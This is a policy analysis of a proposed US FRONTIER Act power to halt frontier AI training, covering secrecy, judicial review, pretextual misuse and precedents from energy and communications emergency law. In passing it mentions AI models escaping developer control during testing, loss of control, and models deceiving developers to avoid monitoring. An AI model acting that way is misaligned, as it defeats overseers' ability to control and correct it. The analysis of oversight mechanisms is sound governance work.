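The Constitution gives a developer some protection against political demands. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. A Secretary who threatened a stop order unless a model changed its answers about an election would face a similar claim. But courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit. A developer has a stronger claim if officials punish it for what its executives have said.

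Anthropic also benefited from a quick ruling. Lin blocked the government's measures 27 days after Trump announced them, whereas the FRONTIER Act would normally prevent a court from stopping a provisional order. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while reviewing it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which a court could also say of most stop orders.

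A developer could also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a single person can bring such a claim. But the government usually wins if it can give a rational reason for the difference in treatment. A Secretary could easily find a reason, because two frontier models always differ in some technical respect.

The bill's conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover verifiers and auditors. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a large developer and the firm that audits its safety plan cannot have a financial interest in each other. The rules do not cover a competitor that reports a flaw. A separate criminal law generally stops a Secretary from taking part in decisions that affect his own finances. That law does not apply to the president, and it would not stop a Secretary from helping a company whose owner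 had donated to the president's campaign.

Congress could help most by requiring every stop order to explain why comparable models did not receive one. Testing several models before acting might take too long in an emergency, so the law could let the Secretary issue a provisional order and publish the comparison within ten days. By then, a Secretary with a good reason for choosing one company should be able to give it. A Secretary who was helping a competitor would have to invent a technical difference, which tests of the competitor's model could disprove.

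## Secrecy and who can check an order

If a Secretary of Commerce published test results comparing frontier models, criminals could use them to choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Officials therefore have good reason to keep parts of a stop order secret. But that secrecy would also protect an official who had stopped a company for some other purpose.

### What needs to stay secret

If a model can give someone working instructions for a toxin, an order explaining how testers obtained them would help others do the same. Describing a flaw in a model's safeguards creates a similar problem, but usually for a shorter time. In June, a full account of the technique Amazon's researchers found would have let anyone bypass Fable 5's safeguards until Anthropic trained its new classifier. Security researchers deal with this problem in ordinary software by delaying publication. Google's Project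 Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

Developers also want secrecy. An order could reveal how large a training run is, what data it uses and when the company expects to finish, all of which competitors would like to know.

These reasons apply differently to training. Outsiders can't use an unfinished model, so a description of its weak safeguards is of little use to criminals unless a released model has the same weakness or somebody steals the weights. Trade secrets matter more, because the company has not yet announced the model. But a Secretary could protect them and still tell the public which company he had stopped, the date, and the kind of danger involved.

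The published version of an order might state only that a model showed a dangerous hacking ability. The withheld pages might contain 20 alarming test results or a single ambiguous one. They might also contain a condition for lifting the order that concerns a new data centre more than hacking. Independent testers, who would be most likely to notice weak evidence, would not see those pages.

### Disclosure under sanctions, tariff and export law

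The US Treasury publishes the names of the people it sanctions because banks need to know whose accounts to freeze. Tariffs also have to be public, because importers and customs officers need to know the rates. But only one company, and perhaps its cloud supplier, has to obey a stop order, so officials could enforce one without telling anyone else.

| Measure | Does the public learn of it? | What officials disclose about their reasons |
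|---|---|---|
| Sanctions listing | Yes | Usually a short public summary; the target can request the unclassified record |
| Section 232 tariff | Yes | The Commerce Department's report, without classified or proprietary parts, and a statement to Congress |
| Is-informed letter | Only if the recipient or an official reveals it | Nothing to the public |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary need not publish it | A preliminary basis, to the developer and Congress |
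| Final order under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, with redactions | A written finding and its factual basis |

Of the three existing measures, an is-informed letter is most like a stop order because it also names one company and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department could have ended speculation about its motives in June by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Officials could have published this guidance without explaining how to bypass the safeguards.

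Recipients sometimes reveal these letters themselves. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. A listed AI developer might have to tell its investors about an order that delayed an important model. But it would give its own version of events, and a privately owned developer might say nothing.

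### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The U.S. House bill would require the Secretary to publish every final order, renewal, and decision to rescind all or part of an order, but it sets no deadline for publication. The Secretary could redact material to protect trade secrets, a developer's security measures, public safety or national security, but would have to describe the kind of material removed and explain why.

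These rules would have made the June episode more visible. If Lutnick had used a provisional order, his decision on 26 June to restore Mythos 5 for some customers would probably have counted as a partial rescission, and his decision on 30 June as a full one. He would have had to publish both decisions and his reasons for them.

However, the Secretary could have avoided publishing anything by letting the order lapse. A Secretary who had privately won a concession might prefer that, and so might a developer embarrassed to have made one. The developer would lose some time waiting, though it could shorten the wait by asking for a hearing. The simplest remedy would be to make the Secretary publish every provisional order within ten days, with the same redactions, and announce when it ended.

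Section 8 does not forbid the developer from publishing an order it receives. This protection is important, since the public learned about the June letter from Anthropic. But it works only if the developer wants the order to be public.

Journalists could request a provisional order under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies often take months to answer, and the Act exempts classified material and trade secrets. The bill also exempts the reports that independent verifiers submit to the government. An outsider who obtained an order might therefore be unable to see the assessment that supported or contradicted it.

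#### Notice to Congress

Congress would learn much more than the public. Within three days of issuing any order, the Secretary would have to send a copy to the commerce and judiciary committees of the Senate and their counterparts in the House. For a provisional order, he would include the preliminary basis, any technical assessment, and any written explanation of why the developer had no chance to fix the problem first. He would also have to notify the committees within seven days of an order ending, even if it had lapsed, and report twice a year on his use of the power.

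The notices would have to be unclassified as far as practicable, but the Secretary could put sensitive material in a classified annex. Members could question him about an annex in private, but they could not easily explain to voters or an outside engineer why they found it unconvincing.

Notice to Congress also works best when the opposing party controls the committees, as it will from January 2027. A chairman from the president's own party has less reason to embarrass a Secretary, and members of the minority usually cannot issue subpoenas.

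A president can also ignore a duty to notify. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

### The review timetable

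A developer that wanted to contest a provisional order would have to start with the Secretary. The table shows the main dates, and what they would have been if Lutnick had served such an order on 12 June.

| Day | What happens under section 8 | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the order, which takes effect at once | 12 June |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy | 15 June |
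| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | 22 June |
| 30 | Decision due, if the developer asked on day 0 | 12 July |
| 37 | The order lapses in that case, unless a final order has replaced it | 19 July |
| 40 | Decision due, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask | 22 July |
| 45 | The order lapses at the latest | 27 July |

Lutnick lifted the real restrictions on 30 June, day 18. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first evening, the decision would not have been due until 12 days after he lifted them. No court would have ruled on whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the order. An 18-day order would cost about $1.1 billion, at the roughly $62 million a day assumed earlier for halting a leading developer's training.

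The hearing would still be useful because the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information he relied on, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. Some developers already have staff who can read such material, as Anthropic did when it held a Top Secret clearance. But a developer might not see favourable test results the Secretary had ignored.

He could also choose the hearing officer, who might be one of his subordinates, and he would make the final decision. He would need to show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it for evidence that supports a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is probably true. That standard is sensible in the first few days of an emergency, but it is weak for a decision made a month later.

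#### When a court could intervene

A court could not review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. If he never did, no court could ever review it. The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different, but a developer could not immediately ask a judge to enforce that rule, because the second order would also be provisional.

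The only exception is for a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could argue that Congress had given the Secretary too much power, but it is less clear whether the developer could argue that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticising the president, the kind of argument that won in Judge Lin's court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said Congress must speak clearly if it wants to prevent courts from hearing constitutional claims, so a judge might well allow the argument, but the developer would first have to spend time on whether the judge could hear it.

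Once the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the final order came on day 45 and the court took 27 days to rule, the same time Anthropic waited for relief from Lin, the developer would get relief on day 72, after losing about $4.5 billion.

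The court might well take longer than that. Lin's first ruling was a preliminary injunction, for which a challenger normally has to show that it is likely to win and will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The bill would let the court suspend a final order only if the court "determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, that wording would require the judge to decide the main question before granting temporary relief. The government, by contrast, could get an injunction from the same court against a disobedient developer without showing irreparable harm.

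Export law already gives companies little more than this, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A company usually has to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The FRONTIER Act would improve on the June letter once an order became final, but for the first 45 days a developer might have fewer grounds for going to court than Legion had.

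### Whether early injunctions would be dangerous

The bill's supporters can defend the delay. A judge who had to rule within two days would depend on experts chosen by the two sides, and might not understand the evidence. If the judge wrongly lifted an order against a model that was about to escape its developer's control, nobody could undo the result, whereas the money and time a developer lost to a mistaken order would be serious but recoverable losses. A developer with expensive lawyers would also challenge every order, including the justified ones, and would need only one sympathetic judge to get an order lifted.

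This is a strong argument against suspending an order automatically whenever a developer sues, but a weaker one against letting a judge review the order. Judges as cautious as the ones who left the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in force would seldom lift an order backed by serious technical evidence. In an early review, they would mainly lift orders that had almost no evidence behind them or that officials had openly tied to some other demand.

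The defence is also weaker for training than for a model already attacking computers. A judge could let a training run continue but forbid the developer to release the model, connect it to the internet or use it for internal work. Some risk would remain, since a model can escape during testing, but the judge would have options between a complete halt and no restrictions.

Congress could keep provisional orders in force for ten days without court review, then let a judge suspend one if the government failed to produce credible evidence of the danger. A developer that received an improper order would still lose about $620 million, based on the figures above. That is a large loss, but under most alternatives, either the developer would have no remedy for a month or more, or a judge would have to decide a technical dispute overnight.

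### California's safeguards

According to UA.News, California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes instead that state officials have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model before issuing an order. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Al Bayan adds that the order would stay in force while the case continued.

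This addresses most of the worry about slow courts, because officials would not have to wait for a judge. A judge could still lift a justified order, but California seems to think that risk is worth taking to make its officials defend an order while it still matters.

The report would also require officials to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat, and to rescind an order once the immediate danger has passed. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule on rescission, but it does not require the Secretary to choose the least restrictive order that would work. Under a least-restrictive rule, a developer could accept in court that its model was dangerous and still object that the state had stopped a whole training run when blocking one kind of fine-tuning would have been enough.

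Developers would have first responsibility for containing a problem, and the state would intervene only if they could not or would not act. This would make it harder to issue a surprise order. An official with a secondary motive would have to either wait for a developer to fail or claim that its response was inadequate, and the developer could point to what it had done.

After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what happened, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, so even an order lasting only a few days would receive some scrutiny. However, the office is part of the state government, and it advised on the report that proposes these powers. Its investigators might also examine only whether a model was dangerous, and not why officials had stopped one company and spared another. The state could have its auditor or the legislature investigate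 how officials made that choice, with access to their messages.

Other recommendations would produce better evidence before an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes independent testing throughout training and development, not just before release. Johnson reports that the panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Whistleblowers may be especially useful if a company and an official have agreed on a concession that neither wants to reveal.

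California might not tell the public much, though. The Legislature has already exempted three kinds of documents from the state's public records law: critical safety incident reports, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports. These documents would probably contain much of the evidence behind a stop order. The exemption is sensible, since companies may report problems more frankly in private, but it means outsiders have to rely on what the state chooses to release.

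### How closely courts and inspectors look at secret findings

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading American case on secret evidence, shows the risk of taking officials at their word. In 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When one engineer's daughter obtained the declassified report in 2000, it described poor maintenance and said little or nothing about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details of the aircraft might have been useful to an enemy. The Air Force may not have lied, but its secrecy also hid evidence of its negligence.

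Judges have demanded more of the government when they could read the evidence. In January 2021, the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, partly because its founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs. A judge found that hundreds of other business leaders had received the same award, and blocked the listing 57 days after it was announced. That is quick for a court, but a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have expired by then.

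In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms, but not to see the classified evidence. The ruling came nearly two years after the order. If the same principle applied to a final stop order, a Secretary could protect a weak case by classifying the tests behind it, unless the developer had staff with security clearances and the Secretary was willing to show them the material.

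Judges who hear only the government's side rarely refuse its requests. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents granted roughly 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. The court's defenders point out that it often makes the government change an application before approving it. Still, a judge is unlikely to notice an omission from an application when nobody present has a reason to mention it.

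Inspectors have found such omissions later. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general identified 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four. The inspector general then examined 29 unrelated applications and in 2021 reported more than 400 failures to follow the FBI's fact-checking rules. He could read internal messages and interview the people involved, which outsiders can almost never do.

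Even with that much access, the inspector could not settle the question of motive in the Page case. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents had deliberately misled the court, but also said they had not satisfactorily explained their errors. A developer that had only the Secretary's evidence would find it much harder to prove that an order was a pretext.

Inspectors are also slow. The report on Page appeared more than three years after the first application. A president can also remove inspectors, as Trump did in 2025. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office, which does not answer to the president, to review every stop order within six months. A late review would not compensate the developer, but a Secretary might hesitate to trade an order for a concession if he expected auditors to read his messages while he was still in office.

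States can occasionally provide a second opinion as well. After the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, California issued an order that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, lets the state's chief information security officer review whether federal procurement changes improperly restrict purchases. The firm thinks the order was meant to protect state agencies from federal decisions that California regards as politically motivated. A state could not lift a federal stop order, but if its licensed verifiers had already tested the model, its officials would be among the few people outside Washington who could judge whether the Secretary's account was plausible.

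## What follows if genuine emergencies are rare

A Secretary of Commerce might hold a stop power for ten years and face only one real emergency. There are two opposite views of how that would affect the power.

One view is that rare use protects developers from misuse of the power. Each order would attract attention, no office would need to issue orders to justify its budget, and officials would have few past orders to copy, whereas they have many for sanctions.

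The other view is that rare use makes misuse easier. If ten earlier orders had each been issued after a model failed a biology safety test, an eleventh that followed a quarrel about data centres would look odd, but there would be nothing to compare a first order with. The government would also have to pay evaluators and lawyers between emergencies. An office that has issued no orders for six years may look for other uses for its power, especially when Congress reviews its funding.

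### What rarity does to the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a genuine emergency occurs once a decade and the Secretary always responds with an order. Suppose also that four times a year an order would help him with some other aim and he has a technical excuse for one, and that he issues the order in 5 per cent of those cases.

Pretextual orders per year: 4 × 0.05 = 0.2

Share of all orders that are pretexts: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = two thirds

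If there were two genuine emergencies a year instead, the share would fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 2), or about 9 per cent.

| Genuine emergencies | Genuine orders in ten years | Pretextual orders in ten years | Share that are pretexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Two a year | 20 | 2 | 9% |

The number of misuses is the same in both rows. When emergencies are rare, a critic who predicts that most stop orders would be pretexts could therefore be right even if officials almost always resisted temptation. How rare emergencies are affects how suspicious an outsider should be of any one order, and how much protection the public gets in return for tolerating some misuse. It changes the number of misuses only if it affects how often officials are tempted or give in.

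The two views differ mainly on the 5 per cent figure. If publicity cut it to 1 per cent, there would be one pretext every 25 years, and pretexts would make up 29 per cent of orders. If idle staff and a lack of precedent raised it to 10 per cent, there would be two pretexts every five years, and they would make up 80 per cent of orders.

When genuine emergencies are rare, a verifier's referral is also less reassuring. In the earlier example, where 20 per cent of orders were pretexts, a referral reduced the chance of a pretext to about 3 per cent. If two thirds of orders are pretexts, a referral from an equally reliable verifier reduces the chance only to 20 per cent. An order without a referral then has a 90 per cent chance of being a pretext.

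Even so, a power that officials mostly misuse could be worth having. On the earlier estimate, a 45-day halt to training costs a leading developer about $2.8 billion, so 0.2 pretextual halts a year would cost about $560 million a year. The one genuine order each decade would therefore have to prevent more than $5.6 billion of harm. Preventing an incident just above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would not be enough, but preventing an epidemic would be worth far more. This calculation leaves out the damage pretextual halts could do to elections or competition, and assumes the genuine order works. Still, it supports the halt advocates' point that counting orders is the wrong way to judge the power.

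### Emergency orders to power plants

The rarity of emergencies could make officials more or less likely to give in, and invented numbers cannot show which. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, offers some evidence. It lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and grids to connect during a war, or whenever he determines that a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes" have created an emergency. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lets one official decide the facts and give an order to a named company without a hearing first.

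The Congressional Research Service says the main wording has not changed since 1935. Its reports provide the figures below, although those for the years before 2000 come from a single outside compilation.

| Period | Times used | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 22 | Wartime power shortages |
| 1945 to 1977 | 7 | Not listed |
| 1977 to 2000 | 0 | |
| 2000 to 2024 | 16 | Storms, heat waves, a blackout and missing power lines |
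| January 2025 to 1 October 2026 | 23 | 12 weather events, 7 plants about to close and 4 other shortages |

The figures from 2000 onwards count events, and one event can lead to many orders. Winter Storm Fern led to 20 in early 2026.

For decades, the record supported the view that rare use of an emergency power protects against its use for other purposes. The Energy Department took over the power to issue emergency orders in 1977 and apparently did not use it for more than 20 years, which suggests its staff were not eager to find uses for it. Its 1981 regulations told utilities not to rely on emergency orders in place of long-term planning. In August 2017, under Trump, the department rejected a request from the coal company Murray Energy for an order to stop coal plants from closing.

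National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* describes all 21 orders from 1977 to 2024 as responses to short-term crises. But the Congressional Research Service describes an order, renewed several times, that let two coal-fired units in Virginia exceed mercury limits from June 2017 to March 2019 while a transmission line was being built. That emergency lasted more than 20 months, though the order was not drift, since somebody had asked for it and the grid needed the electricity.

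The department's May 2025 order to the Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, came eight days before the plant was due to close. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. According to Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, the owner, Consumers Energy, had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on replacing the plant's output. They say this was the first time the department had used section 202(c) on its own initiative. The department later gave similar orders to six other plants, in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. The grid operator does not appear to have asked for help in any of these cases.

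Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), a law firm's note, counts more than 40 orders and extensions that delayed closures. That figure is hard to reconcile with the National Law Review's total of 61 orders of every kind in two years, because Winter Storm Fern accounted for 20 orders and the heat waves for many more. By either count, the department has issued more orders in two years than in the previous 47 years.

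#### The government's defence

The department has a reasonable argument that the grid faces a growing risk. In July 2025 it projected that electricity demand would rise by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it for data centres. In its low-supply scenario, the number of hours each year when demand exceeds supply would rise from about 8 to 817. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that keeping coal plants available has prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives", according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*.

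In a March 2026 brief, the department also argued that section 202(c) "broadly defines what constitutes an emergency" and that its opponents were inventing limits, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). The section's phrase "other causes" gives this argument some support.

However, the department warned that its projection did not mean grid operators would let shortages get that bad. Klass and Owen also point out that some of the plants could not generate electricity when the orders arrived, and keeping a broken plant open adds little electricity over the next 90 days. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* places the orders among several measures to help the coal industry, including a plan to spend nearly $700 million on coal plants and exports. Some officials may sincerely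 fear blackouts, but the choice of plants is hard to explain without a wish to help coal, so the orders look like a secondary use for industrial policy.

#### What the court made of a sparse record

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. Michigan's lawyer told the judges that the department's reading of the law would let the Secretary override any state's planning "with no limiting principle", according to Utility Dive. On 11 September 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously set the order aside in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*.

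The department had cited a possible shortage in summer 2025, but the forecast it relied on showed that the region had adequate resources for normal peak demand, according to the National Law Review. On rehearing, the department had argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, which the judges considered even further from an emergency. They held that the Secretary may act only when a danger to the grid requires an immediate response from his department in particular, because the states are normally responsible for planning. The Secretary could still act on a distant danger, for example if a failing nuclear plant would cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now, and the state would not act.

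The judges relied partly on how rarely the department had used the power. The D.C. Circuit called it "rarely used" and contrasted the Campbell order with earlier responses to war and extreme weather. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) reports that the judges also thought the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions". The court could recognise the order as unusual because it had a few dozen uses over 80 years to compare it with. A judge reviewing the first stop order would have no earlier orders for comparison, and would also lack the Federal Power Act's clear division of work between states and the federal government.

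Publicity led opponents to go to court but did not deter officials. On 13 November, two months after losing the case, the department issued its seventh order for the same plant. It has asked the full court for a rehearing. *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a group of states led by West Virginia supports the request.

There is also little sign that idle staff caused the change. It followed an April 2025 executive order in which Trump told the department to "streamline, systemize, and expedite" its emergency process. The power to impose Section 232 tariffs was also little used until a president wanted to use it.

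### Wartime control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 has so far not been used for other purposes. It lets the president take over or close telephone and telegraph networks during a war or the threat of one. For radio stations, a national emergency is enough.

Franklin Roosevelt invoked section 706 after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the government silenced amateur radio operators for the rest of the war. In 1951, Harry Truman used the section to prepare a system that would take most radio stations off the air during an air raid, so that enemy bombers could not navigate by their signals. No president is known to have closed a civilian network under section 706 since the Second World War.

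This is encouraging, because section 706 has several features that critics of a stop power fear. Its wording is vague, it covers an important industry, and it would let a president silence opponents. But presidents may have held back because closing a network would have angered millions of customers. An order to stop training would have no immediate effect on the public, so a Secretary would have less reason to fear public anger.

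Section 706 also came up in the 2010 debate over a proposed "internet kill switch". The bill's sponsors said that the 1934 law already gave the president broad power over communications and that their bill would give him a more precise one. Lieu now makes much the same argument for his own bill, with export controls as the broad existing power. No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet since the 2010 bill failed. A loosely defined old power can therefore stay unused after Congress declines to replace it, although the June order against Anthropic shows that such powers are sometimes used.

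Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat then in the House, later tried to narrow section 706. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* describes these limits:

- The president could act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, by the least restrictive means.
- He would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours, and the notice would normally be public.
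- The shutdown would end after 48 hours unless three fifths of each chamber, including a quarter of the minority party, approved it.
- If Congress did not approve, he could not repeat the shutdown unless the circumstances were completely different.
- The Government Accountability Office would report on each use within 90 days, and the government would compensate providers and their customers.

Congress never passed this bill either. Few people will campaign to fix a law that has not hurt anybody since the 1940s. By contrast, after the Energy Department began keeping plants open, members of Congress introduced two bills to limit section 202(c). One would let the department delay a closure only if the grid operator asked and nothing else would meet the emergency. The other would restrict orders to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months.

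A disadvantage of rare use is that a badly drafted power can go unrepaired for decades if nobody uses it. If officials used it every month, opponents would soon want Congress to repair it. Congress would have its best chance to limit a stop power when it creates one.

### The powers that nobody studies

People mostly write about emergency powers that have caused trouble, so the famous cases make drift look more common than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 standing emergency powers. Officials have never used 70 of them, have used 20 properly and have misused 10. If scholars study all 10 misused powers and only two of the others, 83 per cent of the powers they study will have drifted. The true figure is 10 per cent of all powers, or a third of those officials have used.

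The real American figures suggest a similar bias. Casey and colleagues count only nine declarations of national emergency up to January 2024 that relied entirely on laws other than IEEPA, so presidents have probably never used most of the 117 statutes available to them. The exact share is uncertain because one declaration can invoke several statutes.

Congress created a little-noticed emergency power in 2015, when it added Section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The section lets the Energy Secretary give orders to grid companies after the president declares an emergency over a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm. A 2018 rule sets out whom the Secretary would consult, how he would send an order and how a company could object, and it commits the department to training and exercises with the industry. No president appears to have declared such an emergency.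 This is some evidence that staff who prepare to use a power don't naturally look for reasons to use it, although the Secretary can't act until the president makes a separate declaration, which may have helped.

Critics can fairly reply that many unused powers offer officials nothing they want. A stop power would be more tempting because it would give them influence over some of the world's most valuable companies. A power can also look safe for a long time before officials use it for other purposes. In 2024, a researcher would probably have counted section 202(c) among the powers that had stayed within their limits. Correcting for selection should make people less confident that a stop power would be used for other purposes, but it cannot show that it wouldn't be.

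### Renewal on a fresh finding

Section 202(c) also helps show how the 90-day limit in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, might work. Under a 2015 amendment, an electricity order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the department can renew it as often as it considers necessary. The FRONTIER Act doesn't cap the number of renewals either. However, it is stricter about the reasons for them, because each new finding would have to be "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

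That requirement would have been only a modest obstacle to the Campbell orders. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) shows that the first renewal, in August 2025, contained its own determination that an emergency existed in parts of the Midwest. The seventh order cites a report on the cold weather of early 2026. Because the weather changes every season, officials can usually find a new fact to justify continuing the same policy. A Commerce Secretary could do the same with a new test result or news that a rival model had helped a criminal.

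The FRONTIER Act does have some advantages. Opponents of the Campbell order first had to ask the department to reconsider and wait for the deadline to pass, whereas a developer could challenge the renewal of a stop order in court immediately. The developer would also have more reason to sue. Consumers Energy joined the Campbell case to protect its right to recover costs from electricity customers, and left others to challenge the order. Those costs have passed $300 million, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Environmental groups put the cost of the latest extension at more than $600,000 a day. On the earlier estimate, a halt to training would cost a leading developer about 100 times as much per day, and the developer could not pass that cost on to its customers.

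Winning one case might not end a series of orders, though. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost 16 months after the first Campbell order, when that order had long expired and the sixth was in force. Lawsuits over the other plants were on hold pending this ruling. CBS News describes the seventh order as defying the court. The judges set aside only the first order, so the department can say it has not disobeyed them, but it has repeated a policy they found unlawful. A Secretary who lost a case over a stop order could similarly renew it and give slightly different reasons. Congress could prevent this by letting the court review every renewal in the original lawsuit, and by forbidding the Secretary to renew an order on a ground the court has rejected.

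Repeated renewals would also be less suspicious for an AI model than for an electricity emergency. A heat wave ends by itself, so an electricity emergency that needs seven orders looks suspicious. But a dangerous model stays dangerous until somebody improves its safeguards, and if its developer can't do that, an honest Secretary might renew the order for years. A strict limit on renewals could force him to release a model that was as dangerous as it was on the first day. It would be better to require a new test of the model and its current safeguards before each renewal. A pretext could survive one test, but it would be harder to maintain if the developer kept fixing the problems found in each test.

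### Whether stop orders would be rare

All of this assumes that genuine emergencies would be rare, but events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in weeks after the June order against Anthropic. A Secretary could plausibly have used the FRONTIER Act against OpenAI if he believed the next attack might cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Two such events in two months are too few to establish a yearly rate, and neither caused a catastrophe. Even if serious incidents are common, stop orders may rarely be necessary, because a developer whose model has escaped has its own reasons to stop and investigate, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. As an example with invented numbers, if there were six serious incidents a year, a third of them met the Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, and one developer in ten refused to deal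 with the problem, stop orders would be necessary 0.2 times a year (6 × 1/3 × 1/10), or once every five years.

Officials might issue more orders than that, because the Act does not require that a developer first refuse. Frequent incidents would also give them more excuses. The Act defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. It sets no minimum damage for a theft or a loss of control. Such an incident would not justify a stop order by itself, but it could give officials alarming facts to use as a pretext.

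More incidents could therefore increase misuse as well as proper use. In the earlier example, with two genuine emergencies and four tempting occasions a year, 9 per cent of orders were pretexts. If the same incidents raised tempting occasions to 20 a year, the Secretary would issue one pretextual order a year instead of one every five years, and a third of all orders would be pretexts.

Recent electricity orders show that proper and doubtful uses of an emergency power can increase together. Between January 2025 and October 2026, the Energy Department responded to 12 weather emergencies, one more than in the previous 25 years combined, and also kept seven plants from closing. The plant orders were the doubtful ones, and they were easy to identify because the department issued them without being asked, whereas grid operators had requested help with heat waves and storms. A stop order issued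 without a verifier's referral could be just as easy to identify, but only if the Secretary had to publish whether he had received one.
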